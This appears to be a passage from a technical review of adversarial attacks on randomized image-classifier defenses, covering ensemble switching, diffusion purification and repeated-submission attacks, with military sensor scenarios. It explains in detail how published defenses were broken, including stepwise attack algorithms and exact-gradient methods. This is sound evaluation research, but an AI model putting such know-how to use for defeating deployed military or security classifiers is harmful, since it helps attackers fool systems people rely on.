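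The 29% and the 42% are values of a game in which the attacker may use only the listed attacks, each made for one network. An attacker who knows all the networks could build one change against all of them, which would add a column to the table and probably lower the value. The attacks were also weak for their time. The MTDeep paper argues that its system can never be less secure than any network in it, since the defender can always put all the probability on one network, but this holds only for attacks in the table.

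An experiment with adversarially trained MNIST networks shows how fragile such tables can be. The paper reports an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the convolutional network alone, which contradicts the claim that switching cannot do worse. By the paper's table, drawing the networks with equal probability would give 23%, close to the reported 24%, while drawing the convolutional network 60% of the time and the perceptron 40% would give about 16%. But the figures for the strongest attack come from only 20 images, so each image counts for five percentage points and a few images could reverse the ranking.

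### Why averaged gradients can miss the best attack

Pinot and colleagues evaluated their mixture of two networks with an obvious joint attack, EOT with the exact average gradient. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 why this attack can miss perturbations that would succeed.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, and the attacker can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The system chooses between networks A and B with a fair coin flip. A's score for the correct label is 0.9 minus any increase in the first pixel, and B's is 0.9 minus any increase in the second. A network errs when its score falls below zero. The attacker can fool either network by raising its pixel by more than 0.9, but fooling both would take a distance of more than 1.27. The best attack therefore makes the system wrong half the time.

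The average gradient points equally toward both pixels. PGD follows it to the edge of the permitted range, where each pixel has risen by 0.71 and both networks still classify correctly. The evaluator records 100% robust accuracy, but the true figure is 50%. More steps would not help, because with the usual cross-entropy loss, the average loss is 0.60 at this point and only 0.54 at the point where the attacker has raised one pixel by 1 and fooled one network.

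Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, every step of PGD on the average loss is exactly the step PGD would take against a single auxiliary classifier, whose weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights. That classifier may not resemble any member the system draws. The members' gradients can also cancel. For example, if one member errs when a pixel rises and another errs when it falls by the same amount, the average gradient at the original image is zero, and PGD does not move unless it starts from a random point nearby.

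Their own attack, ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), handles the networks one at a time:

1. Order the networks from the most to the least likely to be drawn.
2. For the next network, find the direction that reaches its decision boundary in the shortest distance.
3. Add a step in that direction to the change built so far, and rescale the total to the permitted size. Make the step long enough that the result fools this network, if any permitted change can.
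4. Keep the new change only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise, then move on to the next network.

In the example, ARC first raises the first pixel by 1, which fools A. It then targets B and ends with the pixels raised by about 0.43 and 0.90, which fools B instead. Expected accuracy is 50% after either step, which is correct. If the networks erred at a rise of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the second step would end near 0.79 and 0.61 and fool both.

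For linear classifiers, ARC always finds a successful change to the image, though not always the best one, if such a change exists and every classifier labels the original image correctly. ARC has no such guarantee for deep networks. Their boundaries are curved, so it repeatedly estimates the direction to each boundary and adapts its step size.

Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked Pinot's kind of mixture on CIFAR-10 for five network designs. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by about 15 points under averaged PGD, but did worse than that network under ARC. They may be weaker still, because ARC-R, the successor to ARC that Dbouk and Shanbhag published in 2023, was a better test of randomly drawn ensembles than both ARC and the averaged versions of three standard attacks.

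### Mixing complete defenses

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* extends MTDeep's game to whole defenses and to attacks aimed at several of them at once. Its CIFAR-10 pool had seven defenses: the Barrage of Random Transforms with one and with five transforms, two adversarially trained networks, two spiking networks (which pass signals as discrete pulses), and Trash is Treasure. Trash is Treasure runs its own attack on one network and gives the altered image to a second network trained on such images.

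The team first built an attack for randomized defenses, the momentum iterative method over expectation (MIME). It combines EOT with momentum, as Sitawarin's attack on random transforms does, by adding a fraction γ of the previous step's direction:

new direction = γ × previous direction + average gradient over the draws

Earlier tests had found that plain EOT succeeded on at most 20% of images against Trash is Treasure. MIME succeeded on more than 70%.

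On average, 21.6% of the adversarial examples made for one defense also fooled another. Just 0.8% of those made for the one-transform Barrage fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the usual convolutional network's. This low transfer gave defenders a reason to mix defenses and attackers a reason to target several at once, so the team built an attack called MAGE. It follows a weighted sum of the defenses' gradients and adjusts the weights as it runs.

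The game is a table of robust accuracies, with a row for each defense or small voting group and a column for each attack, including attacks on subsets of the pool. Linear programming finds the best probabilities for the defender to choose each row and the attacker to choose each column.

| | Best single defense, under attack | Mixture, under attack | Mixture, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 63% | 96.2% |
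| CIFAR-10, mixture may refuse to answer | 45% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 11% | 24.5% | 72.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixture may refuse to answer | 11% | 57.4% | 67.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 37 points on CIFAR-10 is for the version that may refuse to answer, where a flagged attack counts as a success for the defender. Without refusals, the gain is 18 points. A refusal leaves a sensor operator who needs to know whether an object is a truck without a label.

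An 18-point gain would still be large, and such different defenses plausibly fail on different images. But the figure is the lowest accuracy under any attack in the study. MAGE relies on the kind of summed gradient that can miss the best attack on a random draw, and the study did not use ARC. The choice of attacks also affects the results a great deal. Adapting MAGE to mixtures that can refuse raised its success rate by 50% on CIFAR-10 and by 85% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the Barrage. Its list of best attacks gives the five-transform version a robust accuracy of 15%, but an attack in another table left only 8.2%.

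### Three studies from military research

Martin and colleagues presented their study at MILCOM 2021, a military communications conference, with face recognition, document sorting and object detection in mind. They trained a diverse ensemble, applied random affine transforms (such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale) to each input, and randomized the system's output decisions. A white-box attacker could bypass the output randomization completely by using a deterministic surrogate, because the attacker has the networks and can compute gradients on a copy that always outputs its true scores.

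They also found that their networks were not diverse enough for a moving-target defense. From experiments against black-box attackers who built their own ensemble as a surrogate, they concluded that the defense depends crucially on attacks not transferring between models. The output randomization is therefore the easiest part to dismiss, and the ensemble helps only to the extent that its models are diverse.

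In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) measured how long a system that switches among networks withstands attack. In each round of their game, the attacker submits an image, the defender classifies it with a network drawn at random from a pool, and the attacker receives that network's gradient and takes one PGD step. The game ends when a network misclassifies the image or after 20 rounds. They played 100 games for each pool on CIFAR-10, with steps of 2/255 and a total change of at most 8/255.

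| Networks in the pool | Average rounds until failure |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normally trained | 2.28 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 8.44 |
| Both versions of ResNet-18 | 5.66 |
| Three architectures, all normally trained | 4.64 |
| Three architectures, one adversarially trained | 5.40 to 5.68 |
| Three architectures, two adversarially trained | 6.76 to 6.88 |
| Three architectures, all adversarially trained | 9.72 |

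One weak network makes the whole pool less robust because the attacker's change carries over from round to round and the attack succeeds at the first error. After two or three steps, the image can fool the normally trained network. The system then survives only while the random draw keeps selecting the other network, which rarely lasts long when both are equally likely to be drawn. Ahmed and colleagues observed that the normally trained network was usually the first to fail.

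Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition for a useful coin flip, q > |η₁ − η₂|, supports the same conclusion. Under ten-step PGD, the two versions of ResNet-18 had risks η₁ and η₂ of about 0.98 and 0.48, which differ by just over 0.49. Because q is the share of images on which the attacker can fool each network separately, it cannot exceed 0.48, the lower of the two risks. On these figures, even perfect diversity could not have made the coin flip better than the adversarially trained network alone.

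The gain from varied architectures is small. Three adversarially trained architectures lasted 9.72 rounds on average, against 8.44 for ResNet-18 alone, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. These averages cover only the games the attacker won. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 still classified 52% of test images correctly under ten-step PGD, so many of its games may have ended without a failure, in which case 8.44 rounds describes only the images on which it was vulnerable. The paper's statement that the attacker always wins is therefore too strong.

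Ahmed and colleagues attributed the failures to similar gradients, since an attack step that helps against one network then also helps against the next. They compared the changes to the image in pools of ResNet-18 and VGG11 and found similarities between 0.83 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But each comparison used a single image, chosen so that a particular side would win. The explanation fits other evidence on transfer, but these measurements are too few to establish it.

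In *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Qin, Wang and colleagues describe a system that draws a new ensemble of one to three networks before every prediction, varying the architecture and the amount of noise used in training. They repeated predictions and counted an attack as successful if the most frequent answer was wrong or if any one wrong label came up at least 30% of the time.

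The experiments tested attackers with different levels of knowledge. The best-informed attacker had every network and learned which ensemble the system had drawn at each step. Another had only half of the networks and attacked them as an ordinary ensemble. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, the attacker with half of the networks did about as well as the best-informed one, and slightly better with PGD. This suggests that, for equipment an enemy might capture, losing some of the networks can be as bad as losing all of them.

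Qin and colleagues also built a pool with one architecture and many training noise levels. Drawing from this pool made the system more vulnerable than an ordinary fixed ensemble. Varied architectures mattered much more here than in Ares, perhaps because their mixed-architecture pool covered seven families of network, while Ares used three closely related designs. None of the attackers averaged over the random ensembles. Even the best-informed attacker used the gradient of a single draw at each of its 20 steps, so the test probably overstates the protection.

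### Whether training can make networks differ

If similar gradients cause the failures, a defender could train networks whose gradients differ. Ahmed and colleagues named this as their next step but did not test it. Existing methods include GAL, which trains an ensemble so that its members' gradients point in directions as different as possible. TRS also diversifies gradients, and it makes each network's output change smoothly with its input, because its designers proved that low transfer of attacks between networks requires both diverse gradients and smooth models. DVERGE instead trains the networks to rely on different fragile features of the image.

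Averaged PGD fails because the networks' gradients differ. In the two-pixel example, A and B have gradients at right angles, and the averaged attack misses both. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* names GAL and TRS as prime examples of training that can artificially raise the measured robustness of a random draw. An evaluator who trains for diverse gradients and then tests with EOT may mistake a weak attack for a robust defense. ARC avoids this problem because it attacks each network in turn.

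Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four networks to be chosen at random and showed that real diversity can help a little. The military evidence is less encouraging. *HybridMTD* reports that Martin and colleagues found too little diversity in their ensemble even though they had trained it with ADP, a method that encourages models to disagree about the wrong labels.

*HybridMTD* (2025) uses ten networks of varied architecture, with no special training for diversity. For each input, the system draws four of the ten, which gives 210 possible groups, and takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random. The experiments covered images, short texts, network traffic records and heart signals. On MNIST, under an attack that alters the most influential pixels, the vote was 94.9% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a single randomly drawn network and 0.3% for an undefended network.

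Two standard gradient attacks on MNIST were too weak to show whether the defense helped. Under them, even the undefended network kept 98% accuracy, about the same as without an attack. On the texts, the gradient attacks cut the vote's accuracy from 66% to between 21% and 22%. The team explained that attacks made for a few networks had fooled most of the pool.

The white-box attacker in these tests knows all ten networks but builds each change against only four. Suppose a change fools exactly those four, always into the same wrong label. The defender's random group of four then contains at least three of the fooled networks 12% of the time and exactly two 43% of the time, so with random tie-breaking the vote is wrong one time in three. An attacker who knows all ten networks has no reason to stop at four, and the draw matters less as a change fools more of them. A change that fools all ten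 into the same label defeats every one of the 210 possible groups. The team left attackers who prepare for more of the pool to future work, so the published figures do not include an adaptive attack on the full pool.

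## Experiments on purification with random noise

Purification has far more possible outcomes than picking a network at random from a pool, because the defender adds a new random number to every pixel value before the classifier runs. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure relies on a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images in many small steps. People normally use such a model to turn pure noise into a new picture. DiffPure starts from the attacker's image instead:

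1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise: noisy image = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise. A smaller α means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from that noise level. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and removes a little of it, and the procedure usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The classifier needs no retraining, and the designer does not have to specify an attack in advance. Nie and colleagues presented both as advantages over adversarial training.

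The added noise is much larger than the attacker's change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9, an attack capped at 8/255 of the pixel range can change each value by about 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The diffusion model has to rebuild the image from its larger structure, and because it has learned to produce natural images, the result should lack the attacker's pattern.

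The noise hides the pattern less well than these figures suggest. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.06, the change has a norm of about 3.3. The noise in the direction of that change has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the pattern as a whole stands out by about ten standard deviations. Whether it survives depends on how the diffusion model treats it. A randomized-smoothing certificate wouldn't cover this change either. With this much noise and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.64 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where the change has a norm of 1.74.

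Adding more noise removes more of the adversarial pattern but also more of the image. *DiffAttack* (2023) found on CIFAR-10 that accuracy on unaltered images fell as the noise increased, while robust accuracy was highest at a moderate level. The paper attributes the weakness of low noise levels partly to short denoising chains, which make the attacker's gradients easier to compute.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

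A PGD attack on DiffPure requires the gradient of the loss through the classifier and every denoising step. Software normally stores the network's intermediate results at each step to compute this gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Running EOT's draws in parallel multiplies memory use by the number of draws.

Evaluators therefore used approximations. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the chain and uses the same amount of memory for any chain length. Others used BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* observed in 2023 that most designers considered BPDA the strongest available attack, and that nobody had comprehensively compared attacks that use the full gradient.

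*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared purifiers on unaltered images and found that BPDA's assumption that a purifier barely changes its input roughly holds for blurring and JPEG compression, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. For diffusion purifiers, BPDA's approximate gradient is therefore that of a different system from the one under attack.

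*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses checkpointing to compute exact gradients. During the forward pass, the attack stores only the image and the random noise from each step. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time with the same noise, computes that step's gradient, and discards the intermediate results. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. In a test with a different purifier and a single CIFAR-10 image, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card beyond 150 steps.

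Even with checkpointing, the attack takes a great deal of computation. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, or 200,000 runs of the diffusion model per image, not counting the reruns and backward passes. The attack took 18 minutes per image.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard WideResNet-28-10 classifier against changes of up to 8/255. They claimed gains over adversarial training of up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points on ImageNet.

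Du and colleagues ran several attacks on this defense using the same 510 CIFAR-10 images and classifier. They checked each finished image by averaging the classifier's scores over 50 new purifications. Without an attack, the classifier was 95.1% accurate on these images when undefended and about 93% accurate with the defense in most of the tests.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
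|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier's derivative as 1 | 86.1% |
| *DiffAttack*, approximate gradients with an extra loss term | 61.6% |
| Surrogate method from 2023, a shorter denoising chain | 50.6% |
| Exact gradients, Auto-PGD | 42.8% |
| Exact gradients, PGD | 41.8% |

All the attacks used 20 draws per step, so the differences come mainly from the gradients. An evaluator who relied on BPDA would have reported more than twice the accuracy found with exact gradients.

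*DiffAttack*, by contrast, reported a robust accuracy of 46.9%, lower than the 61.6% that Du and colleagues measured with its method. They attribute such gaps to counting lucky random draws as successful attacks, which makes a randomized defense look weaker than it is.

Du and colleagues also show how noisy small tests are. They attacked the same 60 images three times, and the measured accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% when they checked each result with a single purification. Averaging over 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55% to 58%. Both ranges are well above the 42% measured on 510 images, so a test on 60 images can mislead even when the evaluator averages over the randomness.

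On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the original figures were 40.9% for a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.4% for WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, but they used only 100 images, so their figures have standard errors of four to five percentage points.

### Errors in the earlier gradients

Some evaluators before Du and colleagues had tried to compute exact gradients. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined those evaluators' code and found errors in every implementation. In one case, rounding in a widely used software library made the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Evaluators had also averaged over few random draws, because standard attack software purified the copies of an input one at a time.

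The most serious error affected defenses that use the input image only to guide the denoising. MimicDiffusion, for example, builds its output from pure noise and steers each step toward the input. Because the steering signal is a gradient, the attacker needs a second derivative, which the software does not compute by default. The original evaluation therefore lacked a meaningful gradient and reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient, used 128 draws per step, and measured 25.8% for a majority vote over 128 purifications.

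A test of DiffPure in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* counts an image as robust only if the classifier correctly labels all 20 purified versions of it. When the test was repeated with corrected gradients, robust accuracy fell from about 56% to 30.9%.

Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, on 256 CIFAR-10 images. They used 10 draws per attack step and compared two ways of counting:

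| Gradient | Right on all 10 purifications | Majority of 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Exact, as computed in earlier work | 36.9% | Not reported |
| Exact, corrected | 17.2% | 39.5% |

The majority figure of 39.5% is close to the 41.8% that Du and colleagues measured with different code, a smaller classifier and 50 purifications. The difference is within the sampling error, which is two to three points for each figure. In both studies, DiffPure keeps roughly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this attack size if the system averages over its randomness. A system that purifies each image only once is more vulnerable, because an attacker may be able to try again.

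The studies disagree about whether purification needs a specialized attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that EOT averages conflicting gradients from different purifications, and they built an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients. Against DiffPure, it beat ordinary EOT by three images out of 256. Against GDMP, a guided purifier, it did worse: accuracy under a majority vote was 25.4%, compared with 16.8% under ordinary EOT. On this evidence, the attack's original advantage came mostly from gradient errors in the attacks it was compared with.

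Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails, under which an attack with correct gradients turns the diffusion model into a generator of adversarial images. The proof treats the model's response to an altered input as a change in its weights, although the weights stay fixed, and the theorem does not quantify how much accuracy an attacker can remove. It does show that the diffusion model is another neural network with exploitable errors, so the attacker can target it as well as the classifier.

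### Smooth changes that survive the noise

The remaining 40% applies to attacks that cap the change to each pixel. Such attacks tend to produce fine, speckled patterns, which random noise disrupts. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that produces smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels. It alters the image, passes it through a chain of smoothing filters adjusted separately for every pixel, and optimizes both the alteration and the filters. It limits the score on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look to people, instead of capping the change to each pixel.

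Against DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 purifications, this attack reduced the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 classifiers to 2.7% and 3.1%. On ImageNet, with 8 purifications, it reduced the accuracy of all three classifiers tested to 0%. Adversarial training did not help, as a purified CIFAR-10 classifier that had also been adversarially trained kept 0.8% accuracy.

These figures cannot be compared directly with those at 8/255, because the attacker is allowed to change some pixels by much more. They matter for military use because paint and camouflage also make large, smooth changes. But the attack alters the whole finished digital image, and Kassis and colleagues did not print or photograph anything.

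Some newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) describes a purifier that optimizes the image with guidance from a diffusion model. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 draws per step, the smooth attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0%, while TARO stayed substantially more robust. TARO also withstood images made against the DiffPure version. But its own designers ran the comparison, and the result depends on whether they computed TARO's gradients correctly, since its optimization is another long computation to differentiate.

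### What purification still offers

Purification protects against the attacks most often used in tests. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier falls to about 0% under attack at 8/255. DiffPure raises this to about 40% without retraining the classifier, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. For changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.7% accuracy under attacks that use exact gradients.

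However, adversarially trained networks do much better at 8/255, where the two strongest on a public leaderboard score 73.7% and 75.3% under the standard AutoAttack. Both are fixed, and their gradients are much easier to compute, but they took a great deal of training. Purification is therefore most attractive to someone who has a finished classifier and cannot retrain it.

That buyer still needs a suitable diffusion model. Du and colleagues tested another diffusion purifier with models trained on different images. It kept 35.5% accuracy under attack with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but 7.7% with one trained on photographs of food. With the food model it was still 82.8% accurate on unaltered images, so ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the problem. An army that wants to purify infrared or overhead images would probably need a diffusion model trained on that kind of image, which is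 hard to train with little data.

Purification is also hard to run on a vehicle's hardware. With 100 denoising steps, each purification takes 100 runs of the diffusion model and one of the classifier. Hardware that runs 2,000 passes a second could handle about 20 images a second, or two with a majority vote over ten purifications. These estimates are optimistic, because diffusion models are often larger than the classifiers they protect. Kassis and colleagues used only 8 purifications per ImageNet photograph because that was the most that fit at once on a modern graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

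Designers can shorten the chain of denoising steps. In one experiment in *ADBM* (2024), a purifier with a single step kept about 92% accuracy on unaltered images and 41% under attack, almost the same as with 100 steps. It used DDIM, a method that normally adds no noise while denoising. With a method that adds noise at every step, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.5% at 100 steps to 17.6% at one. A one-step purifier is fast enough for many devices, but it lets the attacker compute exact gradients with little work. The smooth attack reduced a one-step purifier's accuracy to 0% in the TARO tests.

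### A claim from September 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report results that would put a randomized network ahead of both approaches. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbors toward a common rhythm. They start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs. The network is trained without adversarial examples, first to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify.

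On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy is 86.81% without an attack and 76.63% under the randomized AutoAttack at 8/255, with 20 draws per step. The second figure is the average of five separately trained networks. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with five draws per step and five restarts. Accuracy fell from 79.8% after 10 steps to 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100.

The network resists two common gradient attacks in these tests, and more steps help the attacker only slightly. The attacks use only five draws per step, but this is probably not the tests' main weakness. A network with slightly different training settings scored 76.81% in a separate run without the random starting states. The randomness therefore seems to contribute little, and averaging over more draws may not change the results much.

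The transfer test is more worrying. Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples against an ordinary ResNet-50, and the oscillator network classified only 70.59% of them correctly. An attacker who knows the network can use these images too, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. The white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, and its failure to do so is a standard sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further, but their abstract gives the robust accuracy as 76.63%.

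The result also depends heavily on the settings. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised accuracy on unaltered images to 92% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. The paper lists two runs with identical settings whose robust accuracies are 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the table contains an error or the training is unstable.

Habibi and colleagues claim to beat DiffPure by 5.34 points, using DiffPure's original figure of 71.29% under the same randomized AutoAttack. Later tests with exact gradients lowered DiffPure's figure to about 40%, so a high score on this attack is weak evidence that a new defense is robust.

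All the figures for the oscillator network come from its designers, and their paper cites no independent re-test. Other researchers could run one fairly easily, since the network trains on a single graphics processor and its code is public. They could start the white-box attack from the ResNet-50 images that already fool the network, and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. They could also run the full standard AutoAttack on the version without random states.

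## Experiments that remove the randomness or repeat the attempt

Sharad and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an altered image may fool a model with a randomized defense on some random draws and not on others. An attacker can exploit this by submitting the image again, and an evaluator can fix the random draw to see how much robustness remains. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did both in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), and concluded that designers should avoid randomness whenever possible.

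### Submitting the same image again

Lucas and colleagues call the advantage of repetition the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Their attacker submits one image over and over without improving it, and needs to see only the label. If the model classifies the image correctly with probability p on each independent look, the image survives N looks with probability

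p × p × … × p = pᴺ

| Chance of a correct label per look | 10 looks | 30 looks | 100 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | Below 0.1% |

The formula applies to one image, but robust accuracy is an average over many, so raising a published accuracy to the power N gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model is 90% accurate because it always classifies half of the images correctly and classifies the other half correctly on 80% of attempts. After ten attempts, 55% of the images have been classified correctly every time, not the 35% in the table.

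Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on randomized smoothing, using CIFAR-10 test images with no adversarial changes. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, split the results into groups of n, and took the majority label of each group as one answer from the defense. They compared this with a fixed-seed version of the defense, whose random draw is frozen so that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed constant however often the attacker tried. The randomized version's accuracy fell below it at every n, including 100, the setting in the original smoothing work.

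Defenses that can refuse to answer have a similar problem. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes that its classifier will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if someone submits it often enough. The paper therefore holds the noise fixed across a series of attacks on one image, so that it doesn't count a chance rejection as a successful attack.

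The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the system. Wang and colleagues typically allowed ten, reasoning that a login system would then block the attacker. Kassis and colleagues object that spam and phishing filters keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit. A sensor pointed at a parked vehicle is more like a spam filter, because each frame gives the attacker another attempt without any further action.

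### Successive frames from a sensor

At 30 frames a second, a camera captures 100 images of an object in just over three seconds. If the attacker needs only one wrong label, for example to open a gate, a randomized model that labels each image correctly with probability p = 0.99 has a 63% chance of failing in that time.

An attacker who wants to hide an object, by contrast, must make the model miss it in every frame. If a painted pattern hides a truck in 70% of independent frames, the chance that it hides the truck in ten frames in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The randomness helps the defender in this case, as long as the system reacts to a single detection. But such a system also reacts to every false alarm, and at a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent frames is 63%.

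Frames from a real camera are not independent trials, because neighboring frames show nearly the same angle and lighting, and a difficult view can cause errors for many frames in a row. If each view lasts ten frames and the model's answer depends only on the view, 100 frames amount to ten independent trials, and an object with p = 0.99 survives all of them 90% of the time instead of 37%. A defense that makes a new random draw for every frame removes some of this correlation, since even two identical frames can get different labels. Fixing the seed helps less on a camera than in the smoothing experiment, because the experiment resubmitted exactly the same pixels, while a camera's frames always differ slightly.

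The defender can also take a majority vote over frames. If the model is right on each frame with probability p = 0.9, a vote over 11 independent frames is right 99.97% of the time. With p = 0.4, the vote is right only 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single frame. Voting therefore helps with images that the model usually gets right and hurts with those it usually gets wrong. When frames are highly correlated, voting has little effect.

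In Du and colleagues' exact-gradient tests of DiffPure, averaging over 50 purifications instead of one raised accuracy on unaltered images by about four points but lowered accuracy under attack by about three. Under the weaker *DiffAttack*, the same averaging raised accuracy by six points, probably because that attack left more images with p above one half.

Voting doesn't stop an attacker who can repeat the whole vote. If each look is correct with probability p = 0.9, a majority vote over 11 looks is wrong about three times in 10,000. Over 1,000 votes, which take about six minutes of video, the chance that at least one is wrong is 26%.

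### When a fixed-seed version is worse

Lucas and colleagues say that the randomized version is guaranteed to be no more likely than the fixed-seed version to survive N evaluations of an image. This is true on average over seeds. If 99% of draws label an image correctly, then 99% of fixed seeds label it correctly every time, while the randomized version labels it correctly in all N independent draws with probability 0.99ᴺ, which is never larger than 0.99.

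If a randomized classifier labels each of 10,000 images correctly with probability p = 0.99, fixing its seed makes it misclassify about 100 of them every time. With fresh randomness, it would still classify each of those 100 correctly on 99% of attempts.

An attacker with a copy of the system can find such an image and reuse it on every device with the same seed, which is the weakness of fixed classifiers that Goodfellow described. The Nag Factor does not consider this attack because its attacker never looks for a better image. A fixed seed is therefore safer against an attacker who can only repeat a given image, but worse against one who can choose among many. Giving each device its own secret seed would prevent reuse across a fleet.

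### Three defenses with a frozen draw

A fixed seed is also useful for testing, even if nobody deploys it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advised evaluators to check that their attack succeeds against a single fixed draw of the randomness, then gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls. Lucas and colleagues later applied this idea to three published defenses on CIFAR-10, attacking the random and fixed-seed versions of each with the same form of PGD.

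Randomized smoothing had the same robust accuracy with fixed noise as with random noise when each prediction used about five or more noisy copies, far fewer than the usual 100. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to averaging over nearby points, which works equally well with fixed noise. The fixed-noise version loses its certificate because an attacker can optimize against the known noise, but in their tests an attacker who knew the noise did essentially no better.

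The second defense, EBM-Def, uses an energy-based model, which both classifies an image and scores how likely it is to belong to the training data. The defense adds noise to the image and then adjusts the image to improve that score. Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed-seed versions with one, two and five parallel copies, at four sizes of change to the image, and found nearly identical results. The noise therefore added nothing against that attack, but this doesn't show that the defense is strong. Du and colleagues later attacked a different energy-based purifier with exact gradients, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 7.8% with one purification per image.

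The third was DiffPure, where the results depended on how many noise patterns the system cycled through:

| Noise patterns | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, frozen | 67% |
| Two, alternating | 83% |
| Three, alternating | Same as fully random |
| Fully random | 88% |

### Two readings of the DiffPure result

Lucas and colleagues stress that the frozen version kept 76% of the original's robustness (67% against 88%). They infer that most of the protection comes from the denoising, which doesn't need randomness. But the same results could suggest that randomness matters, since freezing the noise raised the error rate by 21 points, from 12% to 33%. The attack was too weak to support either conclusion.

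The DiffPure paper reported 89% accuracy on unaltered images, so an attack that leaves 88% has barely worked. The 83% figure is also suspicious, because an attacker who faces two alternating patterns could attack only one and reuse the result on the other. Accuracy would then be about 67% on the attacked pattern and at most 89% on the other, for an average of at most about 78%. With three patterns, the average would be at most about 82%. The actual attack did worse than this in both cases, so part of the apparent benefit of adding patterns came from the attack's weakness against multiple patterns. Later attacks with exact gradients reduced the random version's accuracy to roughly 40%, as described in the section on purification.

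Lucas and colleagues also counted only the initial noise as random and left out the noise that DiffPure adds while denoising. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested a DiffPure-style purifier against attackers who knew different parts of the noise:

| What the attacker knows in advance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.3% |
| The initial noise | 45.4% |
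| The noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Knowing only the initial noise barely helped an attacker when the denoising also added noise, but when the denoising added none, the purifier lost almost all of its robustness to that attacker.

Liu and Wei (2025) ran the same comparison in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD with random noise, 59.3% when the attack also used EOT, and 23.7% when the noise was frozen and known to the attacker. On ImageNet at 4/255, the corresponding figures under BPDA were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same whether or not the noise was frozen. These drops are much larger than the 21 points that Lucas and colleagues found, and they weaken the claim that most of the robustness survives.

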